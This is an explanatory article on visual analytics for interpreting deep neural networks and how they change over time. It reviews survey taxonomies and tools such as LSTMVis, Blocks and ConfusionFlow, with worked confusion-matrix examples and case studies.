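# Visual analytics for interpreting deep learning models and their behaviour over time

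## What visual analytics is and what "over time" means

Visual analytics is a field of computer science that builds tools to help people examine large bodies of data by combining automatic computation with interactive displays. Its early applications included climate records, attacks on computer networks and credit card payments. Since about the mid-2010s, a growing part of the field has dealt with deep networks, the layered models behind most current artificial intelligence. A deep network's behaviour depends on millions, often billions, of numbers that are set by a training procedure rather than chosen individually, so an engineer can learn almost nothing by reading them. The behaviour also changes during training, between versions, over the course of a long input, and after deployment.

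### Deep networks and how they learn

A deep network consists of units (also called neurons) in layers. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. One common function, the rectifier, turns negative sums into zero. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and the output layer gives the answer. The layers between them are called hidden layers. La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, use "model" for a network together with its learned weights and write its computation as o = f(x, θ), where x is the input, θ is the set of all weights and o is the output. Running the model on an input to get an output is called inference. The activations of one layer for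 one input make up a representation, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Projection methods such as PCA and t-SNE reduce those points to two dimensions so that they can be plotted.

The main families of network differ in how they connect their units. Convolutional networks, common for images, apply the same small filters to every patch of the image. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps. Transformers, which underlie today's language models, compute for each input how much each part should count. Deep reinforcement learning puts a network inside an agent, a program that observes an environment, picks an action and receives a reward. One complete game or task is called an episode.

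Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. Its last layer produces three raw scores, say 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the probability for cat is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.67. Dog gets 0.24 and fox 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, here cat. A photograph with 0.99 for cat gets the same label as one with 0.40 for cat and 0.30 for each of the others, so recording only the labels loses this difference. Softmax also does not guarantee that about two thirds of the photographs with 0.67 for cat are cats.

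Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. If the photograph above does show a cat, the loss is 0.41; if it shows a fox, 2.41. The training procedure computes the gradient, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a small step downhill:

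new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

This is gradient descent. Training repeats this step on one small batch of examples after another, and an epoch is one pass through all the training data. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an image classifier on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. They used batches of 128, which gives roughly 10,000 updates per epoch, and stopped after 70 epochs, which took about 12 days on a single graphics card.

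Engineers periodically save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint. Anyone with a checkpoint can run the network as it was at that moment on any input. For the periods between checkpoints, only the numbers logged at the time remain.

Weights that fit the training examples may not fit other examples, a failure called overfitting. Engineers therefore hold back a test set and measure performance on it at the end. They often keep a separate validation set for decisions during development. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, lowered the learning rate by hand whenever the validation error stopped falling.

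### The confusion matrix, precision and recall

A confusion matrix counts how many items of each true class the model assigned to each predicted class. Here is one with invented counts for 100 test photographs.

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted fox | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 45 | 4 | 1 | 50 | 0.90 |
| Dog | 6 | 22 | 2 | 30 | 0.73 |
| Fox | 1 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
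| Total | 52 | 35 | 13 | 100 | |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.77 | | |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and accuracy is their share of all answers, here 77 out of 100. Recall is calculated along a row. The model found 10 of the 20 real foxes, so recall for fox is 10/20. Precision is calculated down a column. Of the 13 photographs the model labelled fox, 10 were foxes, so precision for fox is 10/13. The accuracy figure does not show that the model misses half the foxes and labels nearly all of those as dogs. A later checkpoint that correctly labelled five more foxes and five fewer cats would also score 77, so a line chart of accuracy would show no change.

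### The loop of data, model, display and knowledge

The usual definition comes from Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008), who write in *Visual Analytics* that the field "combines automated analysis techniques with interactive visualizations" so that people can understand, reason about and make decisions from very large and complex data. They distinguish it from information visualisation, the older practice of drawing abstract data, because it gives priority to computation from the start and in every iteration. They also warn that any representation favors some interpretations over others.

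*Visual Analytics* (2010), a chapter from the European research project VisMaster, describes visual analytics as a loop between data, models, visualisations and knowledge. The analyst first cleans and transforms the data, then begins with either automatic analysis or visualisation. Automatic analysis produces a model, which the analyst inspects and adjusts through a display. If the analyst begins with visualisation, they must then use automatic analysis to confirm what the display suggested. Findings feed back into the next round.

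Deep networks add a step to this loop, because the model itself is under study and has to be turned into data before anyone can visualise it. *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this step explicit. "Listeners" capture signals from the model, such as inputs, weights, temporary internal states and outputs. Algorithms then turn these signals into ordinary data, such as an accuracy score, which analysts can chart and interact with.

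The animal classifier can illustrate one pass through the loop. The data are the photographs, their true labels and the model's outputs at each checkpoint. The tool automatically computes a confusion matrix for each checkpoint. The user looks through the matrices, clicks on the cell with the nine foxes labelled dog and sees that seven of the photographs show snow. Nine pictures support only a guess that snow causes the errors, so the user has the tool compute recall separately for foxes in snow and foxes on grass, preferably on new photographs. If recall is lower in snow, the user has learned something about the model and can collect more photographs of foxes in snow, retrain and look again. Changing the model, its data or its training through the tool is called steering. Many tools also offer explanation methods, algorithms that, for example, score each pixel by its influence on the prediction.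 A 2022 survey by Alicioglu and Sun accordingly separated "model usage", the techniques that explain a network, from "visual approach", the way visualisation presents data, architecture, performance and explanations.

### Linked views, and what a printed figure lacks

Most such tools follow a rule from Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Shneiderman had rediscovered this rule in ten projects. The user begins with the whole collection, zooms in on the interesting part, filters out what does not matter and opens single items once a few dozen are left. Shneiderman wanted the display to respond to a filter within a tenth of a second.

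An overview is hard to read when the data are large. A confusion matrix for the 1,000 ImageNet classes has a million cells, which look mostly grey when shown all at once. Keim and colleagues therefore propose analysing the data first, then showing the important part, and then zooming, filtering and analysing further. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool called Blocks that lets the user sort the matrix. Sorting revealed that confusions between classes often follow a hierarchy.

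Linked views are several displays of the same data in which a selection made in one is highlighted in the others. Roberts (2007), in *State of the Art*, calls selecting "brushing". A user who brushes the nine mislabelled foxes in the matrix could see where they lie on a map of representations and how the probability for fox changed for each of them from epoch to epoch. The design rests on the premise, as Roberts puts it, that people understand data better when they interact with it and see it in more than one form. It also has drawbacks. New windows soon overwhelm the user, overlaid layers become unreadable, and replacing the old view loses the history. Time is especially awkward to show because animation is hard to navigate and laying time out in space takes up a lot of the screen.

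Visual analytics differs from a static figure mostly in letting the reader choose what to see. Zeiler and Fergus printed their network's features at eight epochs (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64) for a random subset of units. A reader cannot use that figure to check epoch 15 or a unit outside the subset. An interactive tool could show any unit at any epoch for which someone had saved a checkpoint.

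### Four meanings of time

"Over time" can refer to four kinds of time in this literature, and a line chart of accuracy looks much the same for most of them.

| Clock | What changes | What usually stays fixed | A question a user might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs within one training run | The weights | The architecture and the test inputs | At which epoch did the model begin to tell foxes from dogs? |
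| Successive versions or experiments | Whatever the developers altered: data, architecture, settings | The test set, if they kept it | Which photographs did the last version label correctly that this one gets wrong? |
| Steps within an input or an agent's episode | The part of the input processed so far and the model's internal state | The weights | After which word did the predicted rating of a film review turn from good to bad? |
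| Calendar time after deployment | The inputs, the users and the world | The weights, until someone updates them | Has recall for foxes fallen since the winter photographs began to arrive? |

Wu and colleagues define time as the changes in a model during re-configuration, training or inference, which covers three of these and leaves out only calendar time. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to including it by adding two deployment stages to an older scheme of development stages: the use of deployed models and evaluation by third parties. But these stages don't necessarily involve calendar time, because a tool can display a deployed model's predictions without recording when any of them occurred.

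The column listing what stays fixed matters most for reading a chart. If accuracy on a fixed test set rises from epoch to epoch, the change comes from the weights. That inference fails after deployment, because the data can change too. If the number of foxes in the table above doubled and the model made the same proportion of mistakes on each class, precision for fox would rise from 0.77 to 0.87 even though the weights were unchanged. Between versions, the developers may have changed several things at once, so a difference in the display may have no single cause.

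Training time and time within a sequence can also both matter for the same model. A game-playing agent trains over thousands of episodes, each with its own sequence of moves. A chart of total reward per episode shows how performance changes over training, whereas a chart of reward per move shows what happens during a single game.

### From Hinton diagrams to a research field

People were visualizing neural networks long before deep learning. WPI's *Preliminary Research*, a university project report, lists the Hinton diagram among the earliest methods. The diagram shows the weights into and out of each unit as boxes. In *Neural Network Visualization*, Wejchert and Tesauro found it poor at showing change. Working at IBM in 1989, they built a multi-window display that ran while a small network learned. One window drew each weight as a triangle pointing from unit to unit, and others traced the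 path of a hidden unit's weights as a moving dot. Real-time interaction on their workstation was practical only up to about 30 weights.

Even so, they learned something about training from it. On a task of recognising symmetric patterns, the early phase settled the signs of the weights into the hidden units, and later phases only adjusted their sizes. In runs that failed, one hidden unit usually took a different path early and never came back. Which pairs of inputs had the largest weights depended on the random starting values, so comparing two runs weight by weight can mislead. By 1992 there was enough work of this kind for *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1992) to survey.

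Hohman and colleagues report that many credit Zeiler and Fergus with making visualisation popular in machine learning. Their method, a deconvolutional network, runs a convolutional network backwards from one chosen activation to the pixels. It first sets all other activations in that layer to zero. Pooling, the step that keeps only the largest value in each small region, has no exact inverse, so the method records where each maximum was and puts the value back there. It then applies the rectifier and the transposed filters, and repeats these steps layer by layer until it reaches the image. The result shows the pattern in that particular image that drove the activation.

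Across the eight epochs shown, the lower layers settled within a few epochs and the upper ones only after 40 to 50. The pictures need careful reading because each shows the strongest activation over all training examples. When a different photograph becomes the strongest, the picture changes abruptly, even if the unit itself has changed only a little. The displays also led to a repair of an earlier, prize-winning network, whose first-layer filters covered middle frequencies badly and whose second layer showed artefacts from a coarse sampling step. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and halved the step from 4 to 2, and classification improved. This is a single case, reported by the people who built the method, but it includes the whole loop of looking, forming a guess, changing the model and measuring the result.

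Wu and colleagues identified 136 papers on visualising models at the main visualisation conference between 2010 and 2024, with a marked rise after 2016 to between 11 and 16 a year. They drew on a wider pool of papers from 2021 on, which may inflate the later counts but cannot explain a rise that began earlier. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (2020) had already gathered 259 papers from a broader set of venues for 2010 to 2020. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (2023) covers 143 papers from 2016 to 2022, 81 of them on deep learning. It also dates the increase from 2016, but it cannot test that date because the survey starts in 2016 on account of that increase. *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (2024) covers 542 techniques from many venues and reports steady growth since 2009, with jumps in 2021 and 2023. So 2016 is a fair date for the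 start of rapid growth at visualisation conferences, but the subject began earlier. Within their own collection, Wu and colleagues see a recent decline in work on the inner mechanism of models and on how models change over time.

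## Model usage and visual approach in the survey literature

Wu and colleagues count 23 surveys and similar papers on interpreting machine learning models, 16 of which propose a way to classify the tools. The classifications differ because the researchers wanted to compare different things, such as goals, users, algorithms or charts. In *A survey of visual analytics for Explainable Artificial Intelligence methods* (*Computers & Graphics*, 2022), Alicioglu and Sun review 55 papers from two perspectives, which they call model usage and visual approach.

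### The two perspectives

Model usage covers the techniques that explain a network, and visual approach covers the display of data, architecture, performance and explanations. An explanation may be local, concerning one input such as a photograph of a fox, or global, concerning many inputs at once, often a whole dataset.

Alicioglu and Sun's term "model usage" is misleading because it suggests who uses a model and what for. It is unrelated to Hohman and colleagues' category of "model users", people with some technical background but little experience of neural networks, who apply well-known architectures or download trained weights. Alicioglu and Sun do name three audiences (visualisation researchers, machine learning researchers, and end users or domain experts), but these are the intended readers of their survey.

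Other researchers have also summarised Alicioglu and Sun's survey loosely. Wu and colleagues give feature selection, performance analysis and architecture understanding as examples of its categories, but do not assign them to a perspective. The survey's own definition places performance and architecture under visual approach. La Rosa and colleagues describe the survey as covering all of explainable AI, but its introduction limits it to neural networks.

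### With and without explanation methods

Alicioglu and Sun also divide the papers by whether the tool uses a method from explainable AI (XAI). They call work without such methods "visual interpretation" and work with them "visual-based XAI", and they found little of the latter. Combining this split with the two perspectives gives a two-by-two scheme, in which each tool belongs to one category and is described from both perspectives.

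Four tools can illustrate Alicioglu and Sun's classification by model usage and visual approach. LSTMVis examines recurrent networks, mostly for text. Facebook deployed ActiVis for its own engineers and data scientists. VisLRPDesigner works on image classifiers, and DECE works on tabular data such as university applications. The placements apply Alicioglu and Sun's definitions but are not taken from their survey.

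| | Model usage: what explains the network | Visual approach: what the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Visual interpretation | LSTMVis: a search for phrases that activate the same hidden units. ActiVis: a comparison of activations between single inputs and groups of inputs | LSTMVis: line graphs of activations, word by word, and matching phrases. ActiVis: a matrix and a projection, as linked views |
| Visual-based XAI | VisLRPDesigner: layer-wise relevance propagation, which scores each pixel's contribution. DECE: counterfactuals, small edits to an input that would change the prediction | VisLRPDesigner: an orange and blue heatmap that the user can brush. DECE: parallel coordinates, where each input is a line crossing one vertical axis per feature |

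The boundary between the rows is less firm than it looks in the table. Alicioglu and Sun quote a definition from DARPA, the US defence research agency, under which explainable AI lets people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. La Rosa and colleagues quote almost the same words but include much more under that term. They classify LSTMVis under three kinds of explanation: by example, counterfactual and model behaviour.

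Hohman and colleagues report a stricter definition, from a tutorial by Montavon and colleagues, in which an explanation is the set of input features that contributed to a particular decision. LSTMVis probably doesn't meet this definition, because its main display relates words to hidden units rather than to a decision. CNNVis, a tool for convolutional networks, is also borderline because it shows the images that most strongly activate a filter, which La Rosa and colleagues count as an explanation but which would not qualify under a narrower definition. Alicioglu and Sun's finding that few tools use explanation methods therefore depends partly on how they defined those methods.

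### LSTMVis described from each perspective

LSTMVis is named after long short-term memory, a type of recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps from earlier steps. The tool plots each hidden unit's activation as a line across the words of a text. Choo and Liu (2018), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, describe a user who selects the phrase "a little prince" and sets a threshold. The tool finds the hidden units whose activation exceeds the threshold, then searches for other phrases in which the same units are also highly active.

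As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.3 and only units 12, 31 and 87 exceed it. If most of the matches are noun phrases, such as "the old king", the user may guess that these units respond to noun phrases. Hohman and colleagues add that the user can then compare the matches with structural annotations, which are existing labels on the text.

In terms of model usage, LSTMVis explains a network by applying a threshold to its activations and retrieving phrases with a similar pattern. This description identifies the evidence but omits the visual display. The tool records activations and looks for matches without switching any unit off, so a match does not show that units 12, 31 and 87 affect the model's predictions. A script that wrote the matching phrases to a text file would fit the same description, but its user could not see that unit 31 starts to rise two words before the phrase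 begins.

In its visual approach, LSTMVis shows the data as a sequence of words and the local explanation as line graphs over those words. It also shows matching phrases from a large dataset, which go some way towards a global explanation. From this visual description, a reader can see what the user can compare at a glance, and can expect trouble with a network of hundreds of hidden units, which would produce hundreds of overlapping lines. The description leaves out where the lines come from. The same graphs could show probabilities or feature attribution scores, and a rise would mean something different in each case.

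Neither description covers who the tool is for, or whether it is meant for use during or after training.

### Four rival schemes

Hohman and colleagues include both of those points in a set of six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where. The answers can describe a tool in one sentence. For example, to debug a model (why), model users (who) inspect individual hidden units (what) by selecting phrases and finding similar ones (how) after training (when) in a language task (where). The other options for "why" are interpreting models, comparing them and teaching. For "what", a tool may also show the architecture, the weights, many units as points in a high-dimensional space, or aggregated information.

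The "how" question is the one relevant to Alicioglu and Sun's distinction. Its options include both displays, such as node-link diagrams, scatter plots and line charts, and explanation methods, listed as "algorithms for attribution and feature visualization". A tool that draws attribution scores as a line chart therefore falls under two options.

Choo and Liu classify visual analytics tools by goal. Understanding means explaining a model's predictions and inner workings. Debugging means finding and fixing the defects of a model that fails to converge or performs badly. Refinement, or steering, means building expert knowledge into the model through interaction. Wu and colleagues call classification by goal the most popular kind. The goal depends on the user as well as the tool, though the categories are easy to remember. Choo and Liu present LSTMVis as an aid to understanding, while Hohman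 and colleagues also cite it as a debugging tool. DeepEyes monitors a network during training, highlights stable layers and lets the user remove filters with very low activations, so one session could serve all three goals.

La Rosa and colleagues classify by the kind of explanation, and give each kind a question:

| Category | Question it addresses |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which parts of the input did the model focus on? |
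| Learned features | What has a unit, a group of units or a layer learned to recognise? |
| Explanation by example | Which training items does the model treat as similar to this one? |
| Counterfactuals | What would have to change for the prediction to be different? |
| Model behaviour | How does the model react in a given kind of situation? |

Four of these categories already existed in research on explanation methods. La Rosa and colleagues added model behaviour as a category after examining the tools, partly because of game-playing agents. An agent's policy combines past experience with expected future outcomes, so a score for each part of the current screen cannot capture it.

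The five categories divide model usage more finely. La Rosa and colleagues code visualisation and interaction separately, among 38 dimensions in nine groups, so they preserve Alicioglu and Sun's distinction in more detail. They also exclude tools that only monitor or improve performance, such as one that only plots accuracy by epoch, even if it helps the person training the model.

Wu and colleagues start from the model itself. Their "listeners", introduced earlier, come in seven types: input data, training configuration, model structure, learnable parameters, transient state, output results and dynamics. The first six are spatial, meaning that each corresponds to some part of the system, while dynamics is temporal and covers changes in any of the others. A listener can also be passive, leaving the model undisturbed, or active, for example by altering the input to see how the output responds.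 Alicioglu and Sun's two definitions leave out this last distinction, which affects what evidence a tool can provide. LSTMVis is passive, whereas VisLRPDesigner lets the user remove pixels and check whether the relevance scores reflect the model's behaviour.

Wu and colleagues label each figure by listener, then by type of data, type of chart and purpose. They used a language model to assign most of the labels and tested it on 46 papers that people had labelled by hand. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.85 for the listener and 0.75 for the chart type. The chart type score was only 0.53 when the model was given no labelled examples, which suggests that even six chart types are hard to apply consistently from their names alone.

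### Which schemes treat time as a category

The table compares the schemes, again using LSTMVis as the example. The placement of LSTMVis in each scheme is based on the survey's description of the tool, or on the survey's definitions if it doesn't discuss the tool.

| Scheme | Main division | Place of LSTMVis | Place of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alicioglu and Sun | Explaining technique and display, with or without explanation methods | Visual interpretation | In neither definition |
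| Hohman and colleagues | Six questions | Model users, debugging, after training | "When": during or after training |
| Choo and Liu | Goal | Understanding | No category |
| La Rosa and colleagues | Kind of explanation | By example, counterfactual, model behaviour | One of 38 dimensions: training or testing phase |
| Wu and colleagues | Part of the model observed | Transient state, dynamics | "Dynamics", one of seven listeners |

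Of these schemes, only Wu and colleagues' treats change over time as something to observe with a tool. In Hohman and colleagues' scheme, "when" refers to when a person uses the display. If an engineer compares 20 saved checkpoints the day after a training run, that counts as "after training", even though everything on the screen concerns change during training. Hohman and colleagues discuss comparisons between two epochs under "why", as a form of model comparison, and put charts of changing metrics under "how". Someone looking for tools that show change would therefore have to search under three of the six questions.

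The same problem arises with LSTMVis. Its horizontal axis is a sequence of words, one of the four kinds of time described earlier, yet the label "after training" suggests that nothing in it changes. Wu and colleagues count inference as time, so LSTMVis qualifies as temporal under their definition, but their single label does not distinguish a curve over words from a curve over epochs.

Choo and Liu have no temporal category but discuss time in terms of speed. They observe that most tools analyse a model after training has finished, so experts may wait days, and they call for progressive visual analytics, in which training produces meaningful partial results for experts to explore. Alicioglu and Sun similarly list real-time visualisation as a topic for future work.

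*A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* gives time the most prominence, since its top-level categories are techniques used before, during and after model building. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also proposes workflows that run through all stages. However, these are stages of a project, and a tool can belong to one without showing how a model changes. For example, a tool for cleaning labels before training may show nothing that varies over time.

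### How far technique and display are independent

Model usage and visual approach are partly linked, so not every explanation technique goes with every display. Feature attribution goes with the widest range. La Rosa and colleagues found tools that show attribution scores as heatmaps, bar charts, line charts, area charts, matrices, node-link diagrams and radial layouts. Much of this variety comes from differences in the data. Scores for a single image nearly always become a heatmap on the image, while scores for a time series tend to become an enhanced line or area chart. Designers working on transformers had the most freedom, because there was no standard way to show how attention flows between words across many layers.

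The independence of technique and display is easier to see when one display serves many techniques. A t-SNE scatter plot may look the same whether each point represents a photograph, a hidden unit or one step of a video game. La Rosa and colleagues describe tools that plot hidden units, where neighbouring points are units that recognise similar things, and tools that plot game steps, where neighbouring points are similar moments of play. Choo and Liu show a tool that plots handwritten digits, where neighbouring points are digits that a classifier might confuse.

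In a later article, *Visual Analytics in Explaining Neural Networks with Neuron Clustering*, Alicioglu and Sun (2024) code 14 earlier tools by purpose, interaction and how they reduce clutter. TensorBoard, Google's dashboard for training, and a virtual reality tool by Bellgardt and colleagues have identical codes for purpose and interaction. TensorBoard reduces clutter by letting the user expand nodes, while the virtual reality tool spreads the network out in three dimensions. Purpose is not quite the same as model usage, but these two tools show that a tool's aim does little to determine its appearance.

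Other techniques leave the designer little choice of visual form. Zeiler and Fergus's method of running a network backwards produces an image, so tools that use it show that image. Learned features generally appear as image patches or synthetic images for vision models, and mostly as word clouds for text. Tools that explain by example usually list the examples. CNN2DT approximates a convolutional network with a decision tree, so the result has to be shown as a tree, though designers can choose between several ways of drawing it.

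A technique determines the form of its output, and that form narrows the choice of display. In *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, Vilone and Longo (2021) classify methods by that form. Wu and colleagues treat it as the type of data and place it between the signal and the chart. Alicioglu and Sun's two perspectives have no such intermediate step, which is probably why the boundary between them sometimes seems arbitrary.

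Clustering is the hardest case because its purpose is visual, but it is a computation on the network's internals and affects what a user will conclude. *Visual Analytics in Explaining Neural Networks with Neuron Clustering* (Alicioglu and Sun, 2024) groups hidden units with similar activations and draws the groups in place of the individual units. On a healthcare dataset, this reduced clutter by 54% for units and 88.7% for connections. The paper reports that, in the first hidden layer, one algorithm produced five groups and another produced four, with almost equal scores for how well the groups separate (0.632 and 0.630). A third algorithm produced six groups and did best on a different score. Users should therefore not assume that the number of groups they see is a property of the network.

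Interaction also mixes the two perspectives. When a user of DECE locks a feature that an applicant can't change, the user acts on the display, but the tool has to search for new counterfactuals. A reader could discuss the method and the drawing separately if the picture were static, but in an interactive tool the user also controls the method through the drawing.

The distinction is still worth keeping, mainly because it helps to locate the source of a disagreement. Suppose two tools each draw a heatmap on the same photograph of a fox, and one highlights the snow while the other highlights the ears. If the tools use different attribution methods, they may explain the model differently, and someone needs to test which explanation is more faithful. If they use the same scores but one colours only the top 5% of pixels, the explanations agree and only the colour scale differs. Readers can't tell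 which case applies from a label such as "heatmap explanation".

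## Predictions recorded during training

A model's predictions are the easiest thing to record during training. After every epoch, a script runs the model on the same test items and saves each item's true and predicted labels. With 300 test images and 10 epochs, that makes 3,000 predictions, far less data than the checkpoints. The record has the same form for any classifier, so one tool can work with many kinds of model. This method requires true labels, which are often missing after deployment.

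### Three levels of summary

*ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) describes three levels at which an analyst can summarise the predictions recorded during training. The global level has one number per epoch for the whole dataset, usually accuracy. The class level has numbers for each class or pair of classes, such as recall or the cells of a confusion matrix. The instance level keeps every item separate.

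Consider a test set of 100 cats, 100 dogs and 100 trucks, with these invented results at two epochs:

| | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats labelled as dogs | 30 | 10 |
| Dogs labelled as cats | 10 | 30 |
| Trucks misread | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Recall for cats | 70% | 90% |
| Recall for dogs | 90% | 70% |

The model makes 45 errors out of 300 at both epochs, so the accuracy chart has the same height at each. Recall changes a lot, with the model finding 20 more of the cats and 20 fewer of the dogs at the later epoch. It still mixes up 40 cats and dogs in total, so it may have become more likely to answer "cat" without getting better at telling the two apart.

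Class counts can hide changes too. If the cell for cats labeled as dogs contains 10 at both epoch 10 and epoch 15, these might be the same 10 cats, perhaps ones with wrong labels or in odd poses. They might also be 10 different cats, in which case the model's predictions changed for at least 20 cats.

The counts limit how much can have changed. Of the 30 cats that the model got wrong at epoch 5, at most 10 can still be wrong at epoch 10. All 10 of the misread dogs and all 5 trucks could still be wrong. So at most 25 of the 45 original errors persist, which means that between 20 and 45 images went from right to wrong and the same number went from wrong to right. Finding the exact number requires the item-level record.

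### Confusion matrices with an epoch slider

*ML-o-scope* (Bruckner, 2014) draws a single confusion matrix for a convolutional network and lets the user move a slider to choose which epoch's checkpoint it shows. Pointing at a cell opens a sample of its images. If the misclassified images are mostly dark, for example, the developer might decide to even out the brightness before training again. A second view, with the same slider, groups images by their predicted probabilities and shows the most typical members of each group. Bruckner suggests that a user might find a group of distant aeroplanes that look like birds. He proposed a user study but reported no results.

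Blocks, the sortable matrix mentioned earlier, also has an epoch slider and can handle the 1,000 ImageNet classes (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017, *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*). It leaves out the diagonal by default because the correct answers would obscure the errors. It orders the classes by an existing concept hierarchy, so that all the birds are next to each other, and offers a logarithmic colour scale for rare errors. At this size a cell may be a single pixel, so the user can add a faint halo around each non-empty cell.

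With the classes in this order, more than 98% of the errors made by several pretrained networks fell into two large blocks, one for natural objects and one for artefacts. Alsallakh and colleagues then followed AlexNet, an influential image classifier, through training. It learned broad distinctions first. The large blocks were visible after one epoch, smaller groups appeared within them in the second, and by the end most confusions were between closely related classes.

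Alsallakh and colleagues used this finding to add temporary branches to the network, which made early layers sort images into broad groups during training. The top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the model's top five predictions, fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. They had also tested which groups each layer could separate, so the improvement doesn't show how much the confusion matrices alone would have helped.

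A slider shows one epoch at a time, so the user has to remember the others. In the example with cats and dogs, a user who jumped from epoch 5 to epoch 10 would see two cells exchange shades but would miss a spike at epoch 7.

### How ConfusionFlow works

An ordinary confusion matrix shows C_ij(t), the number of items of true class i that the model assigned to class j after a single epoch t. ConfusionFlow keeps the rows and columns but turns each cell into a small chart of C_ij(t), with time running from left to right. In the example, the chart for cats labelled as dogs would fall from 30 to 10 between epochs 5 and 10, while the chart for dogs labelled as cats would rise from 10 to 30.

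The chart can be a heatmap, a thin strip whose brightness shows the count at each epoch. If the user loads several training runs, each gets its own strip in a different colour. The strips are stacked vertically, so they don't overlap as lines would in a small cell. The user can switch to lines, which are more familiar and make exact values easier to read.

Hinterreiter and colleagues replace the diagonal of the confusion matrix with class names so that correct answers don't dominate. An extra column shows how many items of each true class the model missed, and an extra row shows how many it wrongly assigned to each class. The corner where they meet shows overall accuracy. Linked views plot precision and recall for each class, and a timeline lets the user zoom in on a range of epochs. To compare test sets of different sizes, the user can divide the counts by the number of items.

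The runs may differ in the model, the settings or the data. Comparing the same model on training and test images, for instance, can reveal overfitting in one class that the overall accuracy hides. Hinterreiter and colleagues set out six tasks that such a tool should support, labelled T1 to T6:

| | Within one run | Between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Look up values | T1: read a score at a given epoch | T4: compare scores, for example of the final models |
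| Assess trends | T2: see how learning progresses and levels off | T5: compare learning speeds or look for overfitting |
| Find anomalies | T3: spot a sudden spike or drop | T6: relate a failure to a model, a setting or the data |

All six tasks make sense at any of the three levels, and a line chart of accuracy supports them at the global level. Hinterreiter and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier tools and found hardly any that combined time, comparison between runs and class-level detail.

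### Findings made with ConfusionFlow

The main demonstration uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same task. A network trained on CIFAR-10 was less accurate on the new test set than on the original one. ConfusionFlow showed that much of the difference came from cars and trucks. At a typical epoch, the network confused these two classes at about twice the rate on the new test set as on the original. Recall was poor for cars and precision was poor for trucks, so the usual error was to label a car as a truck.

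The gap was present throughout training, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the last checkpoint. Most other pairs of classes looked similar on both test sets, though the charts also suggested a problem with planes. Hinterreiter and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a change in the data. That is plausible, since the network was the same, but the counts don't show how the new cars differed. The new test set was also considerably smaller, so a few unusual cars would have affected the result more.

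A case study with machine learning researchers looked at active learning, which tries to save human effort by choosing the items that people should label next. The researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step they added a label and retrained the model, so the horizontal axis counted labels rather than epochs. They compared three ways of choosing the next digit:

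| Strategy | Next item to label | Accuracy after 50 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The best choice according to the true labels, as an upper limit | Almost 80% |
| Smallest Margin | The item the model is least certain about | Almost 60% |
| Dense Areas First | An item from a crowded part of the data, as people tend to choose | Almost 55% |

The last two strategies had similar accuracy curves but made different errors. Confusion between 9 and 4, for instance, developed very differently over time. Under Smallest Margin, the model confused 8 with almost every other digit, and its confusion of 0 and 8 dropped sharply at around the 35th label. The researchers took the differences as support for their view that human and automatic strategies have complementary strengths, but they did not test a combined strategy in this study. Greedy's accuracy dipped at the eleventh label, just after it had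 covered each digit once, and the researchers linked the dip to confusions among 0, 4 and 9. Repeated experiments would be needed to determine whether the shapes of those digits played a part.

Another scenario concerned pruning, which removes connections to make a network smaller. Hinterreiter and colleagues trained three networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes and shoes. The first was an ordinary network with six layers of 200 units. The second lost 20% of its remaining connections at each epoch, which left less than 4% after 15 epochs. For the third, they reset the surviving connections to their starting weights and trained again.

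The ordinary network's accuracy collapsed to about 30% after 10 epochs, and the pruned network's did the same slightly later. The third network did better than the others from the start and stayed accurate. The matrix showed that the two failing networks increasingly confused different kinds of shoe. Two of the later epochs also had huge numbers of false positives for trousers and coats.

The failing networks did better than the third one on some pairs, such as shirts and T-shirts, and Hinterreiter and colleagues connect their remaining accuracy with this. But they may have done better on that pair only because they labelled a large share of all items as coats or trousers and rarely predicted "T-shirt" at all. A low count in one cell of the confusion matrix is therefore a good sign only if the model still uses that column's label.

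### Too many classes

ConfusionFlow works well with up to about 15 classes and remains usable with about 20. Doubling the number of classes leaves each cell a quarter of the space. Fifteen classes were enough for most public datasets in February 2020, when 368 of the 434 multiclass datasets on OpenML had fewer than 15. ImageNet has too many classes, as does CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 broader groups.

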